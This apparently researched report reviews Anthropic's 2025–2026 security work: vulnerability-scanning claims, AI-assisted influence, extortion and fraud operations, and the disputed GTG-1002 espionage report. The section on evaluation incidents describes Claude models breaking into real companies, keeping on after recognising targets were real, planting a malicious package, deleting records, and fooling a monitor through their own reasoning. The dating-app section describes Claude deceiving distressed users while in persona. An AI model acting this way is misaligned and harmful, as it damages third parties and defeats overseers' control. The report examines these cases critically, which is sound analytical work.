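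Stenberg acknowledged that one scan of one project isn't conclusive. Other companies' AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl's roughly 176,000 lines of code over the previous eight to ten months, so there may not have been much left to find. But his result is a reason not to assume that Mythos would find hundreds of serious flaws in every project.

Curl later joined OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code, and in November 2026 it received 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg did not know which model did the scan. He considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call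 things vulnerabilities, and noted that curl had recently adopted a stricter standard for the term.

### What the public can check

In April, the team could describe very little of what it had found, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch and details would have helped attackers. It admitted that this made some of its claims hard to verify. As a partial solution, it published hashes of documents describing the flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a document, and even a tiny edit to the document changes the hash. Anthropic publishes the hash while the flaw is secret, then publishes the document once it is safe. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check whether it matches.

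Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the details that go into the document, including the project, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce the flaw. A match proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and has not changed since, but not that the flaw is serious or that Claude found it without help. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date a hash first appeared, so a cautious reader would rely on saved copies of the page.

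The totals are on a public dashboard that Anthropic launched in May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first figures to a security mailing list, so they can be compared with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. "Possible flaws" are the models' findings before any human check.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
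| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, was suspicious of the May figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust instead.

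Anthropic had offered three explanations in its May update. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before publication, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first explanation has since become much weaker. Even if all 629 patches in November were for flaws reported by May, only about 40% of those reports would have led to a patch after more than five months. The exact share is uncertain, since Anthropic removed many duplicates in between and may still be missing some unannounced fixes. Overload remains plausible. Anthropic said that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, largely because they were repairing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Judging by curl's experience, maintainers may also be slow because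 they don't consider many of the reports urgent.

The dashboard's accuracy figure also needs careful reading. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, but "real" includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In the curl scan, 41 of 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but the maintainers judged only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's high score and Stenberg's low one can therefore both be right. The firms have also reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this check.

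Severity was harder for Claude to judge. In April the team reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The larger May sample included 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 1,587 were real, but kept the high or critical rating for only 1,094. The April sample may have included lower ratings, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the count of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" was clearly preliminary.

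Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the public list of hashes about three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found details of only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 public advisories. The FreeBSD flaw, the only one with a public identification number in the original announcement, was missing. Ten findings were already past Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and Anthropic's policy was inconsistent about when it would publish. Garrity called the list a "meaningful first step" and said the test would be whether Anthropic kept it up.

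To a fair extent it has. By November the dashboard included the FreeBSD flaw and many others in software such as Linux, OpenSSL and LibreOffice, which readers can compare with the public advisories. But the backlog that Garrity pointed out, the gap between possible flaws and reported ones, grew from about 21,000 in May to nearly 33,000 in November. The later count covers more models, though, and many of the possible flaws will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

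### Other developers' models

Anthropic expected other companies to reach the level of Mythos Preview soon, so a restricted release could only gain time. AISI's measurements suggest that it gained little. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking skills were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

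Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was narrow even in spring 2026. Stenberg wrote that all modern AI models were good at it, and Garrity cited a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a company called AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The evidence for a lead in writing exploits was stronger. Mythos Preview came first on two new academic benchmarks of that skill, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

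On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. After the disclosure, Anthropic decided to check its own tests.

### When Claude broke into real companies

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

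The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also names. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, as is normal in such tests.

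Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

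Claude needed only basic techniques for this, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents provide little evidence about the advanced skills in the Mythos post. They are relevant to AISI's question about defences because at least some real organisations are as poorly defended as a simulation and do not notice an intruder.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which puts most of the blame on the test set-up. It also took some comfort that its newest model had stopped by itself. In September, it withdrew much of this in a longer assessment, saying it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now saw two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away signs that the internet was real and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

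The evidence came partly from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that it wasn't in a simulation, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The September account also said that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post didn't mention.

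Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The July search had missed a set of transcripts showing that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all of the red team's. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the four known cases and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases is reassuring, but the reviewer was another copy of Claude. Anthropic's tests showed that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

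On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test, for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms this.

METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the periods in question and to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

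## Influence operations run with Claude

Outside of tests, people have used Claude to influence politics in secret. Anthropic described one such operation in its first threat report, which is dated March 2025 but came out in April. It described nine more in September 2026.

### The first case

An operator that Anthropic did not name ran about 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote their posts in local languages. More unusually, it also decided when and how the accounts would comment on, like or reshare other people's posts, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The operator kept each persona's details in structured files so that the persona stayed consistent across platforms.

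Anthropic did not identify the clients. The campaigns supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reported that the activity resembled state-sponsored campaigns but that nobody had found a link to a government. Its headline overstates the number of personas.

The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operator preferred moderate messages and long-term contact, and does not seem to have sought virality. This approach makes the operation's effect hard to measure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites the case in arguing that the Breakout Scale, which grades operations by how far they spread, works well for campaigns that seek virality but less well for those that don't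 need a wide audience. A persona that slowly wins the trust of a few hundred voters would get a low rating even if it changed their votes.

### What Anthropic can see

A social media company usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic may see it earlier, while someone is still planning the campaign, choosing targets and drafting material. In the Axios article *Anthropic report*, Basu (2026) compared AI companies to "unlikely intelligence agencies" because of this early view.

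Anthropic cannot directly see what happens to the content after it is published, so it relies on public sources, data from other companies and outside investigators.

Anthropic also can't see operations that avoid commercial models. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that the Russian network CopyCop was probably writing its articles with two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines, where no AI company could monitor the drafts or ban the users. The cases in Anthropic's reports therefore come from people who were willing to send their plans to an American company.

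### The French advertising agency

Anthropic traced one of the nine operations in the September 2026 report to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms and used invented journalists. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts.

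Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. The prompts specified a fixed format, with exact length limits and three or four links to other pages on the site. Such links help a site rank higher in search engines. Anthropic took the lack of a consistent ideology as a sign that the network worked for whoever was paying.

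Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were, but it suspected that at least one had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic counted 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government, and most of the fake personas that first followed the network's X accounts had ties to the country. Those articles were less than 4% of the total, so this customer would account for only a small part of the output. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

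Investigators connected the sites through their shared hosting, which they traced to a single operator account. The domains were also registered from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025. Anthropic gives less detail about how it linked the account to the company.

The report describes no refusal by Claude in this case. Rewriting an article to a set length is an ordinary request, and many of the prompts may have looked harmless individually.

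Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no sign that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, but the sites were active by September 2025 and the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. The network was therefore active for at least a few months, and it apparently attracted very few readers in that time.

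### The Malaysian election platform

Another operation, which mainly targeted Malaysia, sold election manipulation as a product. Its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul.

The actor used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build much of the system. One part combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. Another managed about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before the operation used them. Operators could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The actor's dashboards recorded millions of views for one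 senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

Claude also rewrote articles for a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. Some of the articles came from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, and the site removed the attribution so that they looked like independent Malaysian reporting. The actors also invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups, and presented these claims as intelligence dossiers.

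Claude fully or partly refused requests at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The actor then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. The refusals at most slowed the work, which continued on Claude until Anthropic banned the account.

Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems and again rated the operation Category Two. It was present on several platforms, but there was no evidence that it had reached real communities.

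In a LinkedIn statement on 11 September, BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval", according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The company said it was investigating whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and that it would file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings. Anthropic reported "clear links" to BBS and wrote that BBS itself sold access to the platform. Anthropic's description of the case does not explain the links, so readers can't easily tell whether the evidence rules out a former associate acting alone.

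Anthropic also wrote that the actor had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but that it found no evidence that the actor got one. The MCMC denied involvement on 11 September (Utusan Malaysia, *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik*, 2026). In the fuller statement quoted in Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), it said that the activities described were outside its mandate and that it was studying the report. The denial doesn't contradict Anthropic, which never claimed that the regulator had bought anything.

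The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reported that the youth wing of the MCA party and the Barisan Nasional coalition wanted a joint investigation into the case and stronger laws before the next general election.

On 18 November, The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) reported that the regulator was asking Anthropic for more information. Five days later, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that the investigation had not moved forward because the regulator was still waiting for a response. Anthropic may have reasons to be careful, since the actor had hoped to win the regulator as a customer. But a country can make little use of a public accusation about its elections if its authorities can't get the evidence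 behind it.

### The radio station in Bangui

In the operation with the highest rating, a Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The actor supplied topics and talking points that favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that seemed to come from a Central African newsroom.

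Claude also did much of the station's administration. It drafted a scoring system for staff articles, a three-strike process for dismissal, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The actor then asked it which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the actor gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. The actor also forged government documents and kept files on opposition politicians.

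The actor wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused that request, and the actor switched to claims from anonymous sources.

This case began with a tip from the investigative group INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which studies the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic says INPACT's reporting helped start its review and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic linked the actor to Politology, formerly Wagner's influence branch, and judged that the actor was its local media coordinator.

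All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) shows what this network was doing before Anthropic's report, though it doesn't mention Claude. It draws on 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents, which the newspaper *The Continent* obtained and shared with other media. According to the investigation, Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, and Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in December 2023. The documents list about $1.5 million for influence work in the Central African Republic between January and October 2024.

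The investigation also shows that Claude's refusal mattered, because a false accusation in this setting can put someone in serious danger. In May 2024, Wagner men seized Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, and Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph under a headline about an American spy. The leaked files list 39 articles about him in African media, at a cost of $22,750. Figueira described beatings and death threats in detention. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in October 2025, and he was released on humanitarian grounds in April 2026. Nothing links Claude to his case.

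All Eyes on Wagner's evidence is especially useful because it comes from leaked files and interviews, while Anthropic's comes from activity on Claude. The two are not fully independent, because Anthropic used the tip to decide where to look and took the station's history from the group's work. This attribution still has much better outside support than those of the French and Malaysian operations.

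Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, which means its content had spread beyond social media into other media, such as radio or newspapers. In Bangui, FM radio broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. The French network was rated Category Two because it owned all of the many sites and accounts it published on, and almost nobody else took any notice. The rating doesn't measure how many people listened or whether they believed what they heard.

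### Writers for Russian state media

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media. They used Claude to turn source material into finished copy for newsrooms that already had editors and audiences.

One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then ran the same story so that it seemed independently confirmed. The former editor also spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude for the headlines, captions and voiceover scripts of live broadcasts.

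Anthropic mentions no refusal in this case. In one instance Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

Anthropic found the accounts through its own systems and was highly confident that the users passed their work to state media. It could check this by comparing Claude's text with what the outlets published. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched exactly, a Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and at least one piece of broadcast copy went on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

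It gave this operation no Breakout rating. The scale would be awkward to apply, because a state broadcaster has an audience from the start.

### How far the content spread

The other five operations ranged from a lone operator in Kenya to government officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

| Target | Who Anthropic linked to the operation | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Politology | Four |
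| Audiences in Iran and abroad | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Three |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | Three |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | UAE government officials | Three |
| Audiences on six continents | LKM Company | Two |
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Two |
| Iranians at home and abroad | The MEK, an exiled opposition group | Two |
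| Kenya | An unidentified local operator | One |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | Writers for Russian state media | None given |

Anthropic concluded that most of the content drew little or no real engagement. The Kenyan operator, whom Anthropic found after a tip from OpenAI, had Claude write batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous, and used the same method to advertise shops. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 1,500 headlines, but Anthropic found no evidence that the stories reached people beyond the channels that posted them.

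The widest real reach came through state media, including FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television. This suggests distribution was a bigger obstacle for these operations than writing. Claude made text easy to produce, but it could not bring readers to a new website. RT would have had its audience without Claude, so its reach is weak evidence of how much Claude added.

The ratings are too rough for close comparisons. The Bangladeshi operation got a Three and the Malaysian one a Two, although Anthropic found no evidence that either reached a wider audience. The MEK operation got only a Two when the group's own television and radio outlets carried its material, while the Bangui operation got a Four when a station founded by Wagner carried its material. Local outlets also carried the Bangui material, which may explain the difference.

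Anthropic's account of the UAE operation is also inconsistent. Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its summary of trends, but says in its description of the case that it can't confirm any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If someone did read it out at the UN, a few listeners there could have mattered more than thousands of views on X.

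Websites with few human readers may also have an effect through chatbots. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The researchers chose these subjects because the models would find few other sources, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. They also studied Kremlin-aligned sites, so the result doesn't show whether the French network's articles, which were built to rank well in searches, ended up in any chatbot's answers.

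## Extortion and fraud run with Claude

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report is mostly about crime for money. It includes ransom demands, price lists and user numbers, but no confirmed ransom payments or sales. Such crime should be easier to measure than propaganda, because a victim either pays or doesn't, but any money changed hands outside Claude.

### One operator and 17 organisations

The main case is GTG-2002, the criminal who told Claude that the break-ins were authorised security tests. Anthropic described the campaign as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations in about a month, in healthcare, government, the emergency services and religion. In a shorter summary released with the report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the operator had "targeted" them. It is unclear from either version how many lost data. News coverage is usually less careful and gives the number of victims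 as 17.

The operator threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking files with ransomware. The data included patient records, bank details and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents. In one passage Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but in another it says they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic calls the method "vibe hacking", a term it took from security researchers. The term is a play on "vibe coding", which means telling an AI model what a program should do and letting it write the code.

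The operator worked through Claude Code, which can write programs and run commands on a computer. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped collect passwords inside the networks, and disguised malicious programs so antivirus software would miss them. It then sorted the stolen records and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances and set a deadline of two or three days.

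The operator chose the crime and wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude, with the cover story, preferred methods and rules for prioritising targets. Within those limits, Claude decided how to get into a network, which data to take, and how to word the threats. It used the victim's financial records to work out a suitable ransom. For each victim it drew up several ways to make money, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or extorting the people named in it. Anthropic doesn't specify who made the final choice, but the list of options suggests that the operator did.

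Anthropic has described this division of labour in two ways. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes Jacob Klein as telling *The Verge* that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In its November 2025 report on Chinese espionage, Anthropic wrote that the operator in the earlier case had started with remote-access connections that were already compromised, and that humans "remained very much in the loop". Anthropic was then presenting the espionage case as a major escalation, so it had some reason to stress the limits of the earlier one. Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out most of the steps while the operator kept directing it.

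Klein also said that such an attack would once have needed a sophisticated team. The operator apparently knew how to hack, so Claude mainly took the place of teammates. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective later used Claude for similar but larger thefts, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report.

Readers can check very little of this. The ransom note and the instruction file in the August report are simulations that Anthropic's staff wrote after studying the real material. Even the dates are unclear. In its November report, Anthropic says it identified the activity in June 2025, while Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* puts the campaign in July. The date matters a little because Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. The magazine probably counted back from the August report's phrase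 "just the last month".

### Where Claude replaced a missing skill

Anthropic's broadest claim in August was that AI lets people with few technical skills commit crimes that used to require years of training. Only some of its cases support this, most clearly the North Korean job scheme and a ransomware seller in Britain.

North Koreans have taken remote jobs under false identities since before language models existed, and their pay helps to fund the country's weapons programmes. The FBI puts the income at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Workers in the scheme used Claude to invent work histories, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and pass coding tests, and then to do the work once they were hired.

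Anthropic classified 61% of the activity as work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as scripting and general programming, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as work on the systems behind a website. It judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with already having a job. In its simulated examples, the workers ask how to use Outlook and what a typed smiley means.

Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. Their questions to Claude make that plausible, but chat records only show what people ask for help with. A competent programmer who handed all the dull work to Claude would leave a similar record, though without the more elementary questions.

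Anthropic went further and argued that North Korea no longer depends on years of training at elite universities, which used to limit how many workers it could send. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Anthropic doesn't say how many workers there were before and after they had AI, which one would want to know to test it. Its summary also sounds more certain than the full report. In the report, Anthropic credits "public reporting" for the fact that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, while in the summary it presents this as part of its own discovery.

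Another North Korean group, which infects programmers' computers through fake job offers, created four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending any requests. The group continued its campaign without Claude and went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

The ransomware seller, GTG-5004, had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400. A version with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller said the products were for education and research only.

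According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complex faults without Claude, but produced working ransomware with its help. This is a stronger example of Claude providing a missing skill than the extortion campaign, where the operator supplied the methods. Anthropic names no buyers or victims, so it is unclear whether the seller did much business.

A third product, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, offered scammers fluency in foreign languages. It provided several AI models to romance scammers, who pretend to fall in love with people to get their money. An independent researcher told Anthropic about the bot, which advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning it was good with emotions. Scammers could use Claude to write warm, natural messages to people in the United States, Japan and Korea. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month. Anthropic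 did not estimate how many people those users deceived.

### Where it mostly saved work

Other people in the August report already had technical skills. A Spanish speaker who ran an invitation-only shop for stolen credit cards used Claude Code to improve the software that checks whether a card still works. Anthropic said this work would normally take a team of skilled developers, but also that the shop's operator had sophisticated technical abilities.

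Anthropic put a Russian-speaking malware developer under the heading "No-code malware", although it found that the developer knew well how Windows works. Claude did much of the programming. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the malware might be in active use, but someone could also have been testing whether antivirus programs would detect it.

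On a Russian-language forum, another actor showed how to use Claude to sort data stolen from people's computers and build a profile of each victim from the websites they visited. Doing this by hand would be slow but not especially difficult.

The longest campaign was espionage by a Chinese actor, who used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam. The work covered 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and the actor appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic described this person as experienced with several kinds of system and as using Claude as an adviser and programmer.

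The service that sold false identities can't be classified, because Anthropic wrote only one sentence about it, saying that it was operating and that Claude had helped with parts of it. The details under its heading are copied word for word from those for the card shop, apparently by mistake.

Claude could enable more people to become criminals by supplying skills they lack, or help existing criminals attack more targets by saving them work. Anthropic's August cases include examples of both, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show which is more common.

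### The dating apps

In the largest fraud case Anthropic has described, Claude mainly supplied labour. A China-based studio, GTG-15001, used it to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio targeted Americans and promised them that every profile was human.

Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time (at most 94 per person on average), more small talk than most businesses could afford to pay people to write.

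Users got a set number of messages and matches and had to buy virtual coins for more, so the studio earned money by keeping them talking. Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles they saw. The rest were real people whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow, mostly to reassure users who had doubts. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

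The studio also faked likes and profile visits, and its software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio made its apps behave differently during review so they would pass Apple's and Google's checks.

Each conversation looked harmless by itself because Claude could not see that the app had promised users they would talk to real people, or that the user was paying to continue. Claude received instructions to play a character, followed by messages from someone who wanted to chat. Legitimate companion apps work the same way, except that their users know the character is a machine.

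This explanation is incomplete because the studio also instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A ban on ever admitting to being a machine is at least a warning sign, although an honest role-playing game might also require characters to stay in role. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

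In a small number of cases, Claude recognized the harm while writing out its reasoning before answering, but still replied as the invented lover. These included cases where users said they were seriously ill or in acute distress.

Anthropic doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that Claude normally follows the instructions of the business that deploys it, and those instructions set the role. If Claude considered only that one message, a sympathetic reply in character may also have looked like an acceptable answer to someone in distress. A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably control what it does next. In the hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly recognised that its target was a real company and carried on.

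The pattern would have been more obvious across many conversations, and Anthropic's monitoring does examine each account's conversations together. But the studio reached Claude through resellers that rotated large numbers of throwaway accounts, which probably left little evidence in any one account. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

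Anthropic named ten of the apps but not the studio. The day after the report, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局*, pointed out that nobody had independently verified the findings and that Anthropic gave no figure for losses. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI交友App詐騙*, added that the figure of 25,000 counts people who chatted with a persona, and that nobody knows how many of them paid.

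KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* covers the case and cites FBI figures that Americans lost nearly $1 billion to romance scams of all kinds the previous year, 38% more than the year before. The FBI official KSL interviewed spoke about AI scams in general and did not confirm this case.

### How others received the August report

Most early commentators took Anthropic's account as fact. The security blogger Fortuna (2025) called the cases "eye-opening" in *Based on Anthropic’s August 2025 Threat Intelligence Report*. In *Threat report*, a reviewer at the German news site heise was surprised that an AI company would describe the effects of its own product so bluntly. Constellation Research judged in *Anthropic* (2025) that this openness was winning the company credibility with business customers.

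The consulting firm Forrester treated the cases as a warning for companies. In *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, it wrote that criminals were using AI to run attacks "often without human intervention". That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that humans were closely involved in the extortion campaign.

The best-known criticism of the August report came in November, during the dispute over Anthropic's next report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who agreed with another critic that the new report was odd and added, "Their prior one was, too". In the quoted post, he doesn't explain what was odd about the August report. CyberScoop reports that Beaumont faulted the November report for a lack of transparency and for describing things attackers could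 already do with existing tools.

The complaint about transparency fits the August extortion case well. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, though it shared some privately. Press coverage included no confirmation from a victim or the police. The complaint about existing tools is weaker, because Anthropic's main point was that one person had done the work of a team, which can be true even if every technique was old.

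Outside evidence is better for some of the other cases, but it mostly concerns the crime rather than Claude's part in it. The FBI had described the North Korean job scheme before Anthropic did. Anthropic also published the ransomware shop's address and contact email, so other investigators could look for the seller, but the shop's advertising doesn't show whether a person or Claude wrote the code.

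Anthropic also claimed that its cases probably reflect how criminals use all the leading AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) later gave this claim some support. It describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined an automated chatbot with staff who used ChatGPT by hand. According to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI thought the agency had probably defrauded hundreds of people a month by pressing them to make large payments. Anthropic did not estimate the number of victims of the much larger network on Claude.

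## The November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on companies and governments, and that Claude had done most of the hacking. The report on the campaign is the most disputed of Anthropic's threat reports. Some specialists thought it described a turning point, while others found almost nothing in it that they could check.

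### What Anthropic claimed

The Threat Intelligence team detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's full report, the group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The team confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

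The team spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them, so parts of the campaign may have kept running on Claude during that time. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic did not name the victims, but said those breached included major technology companies and government agencies.

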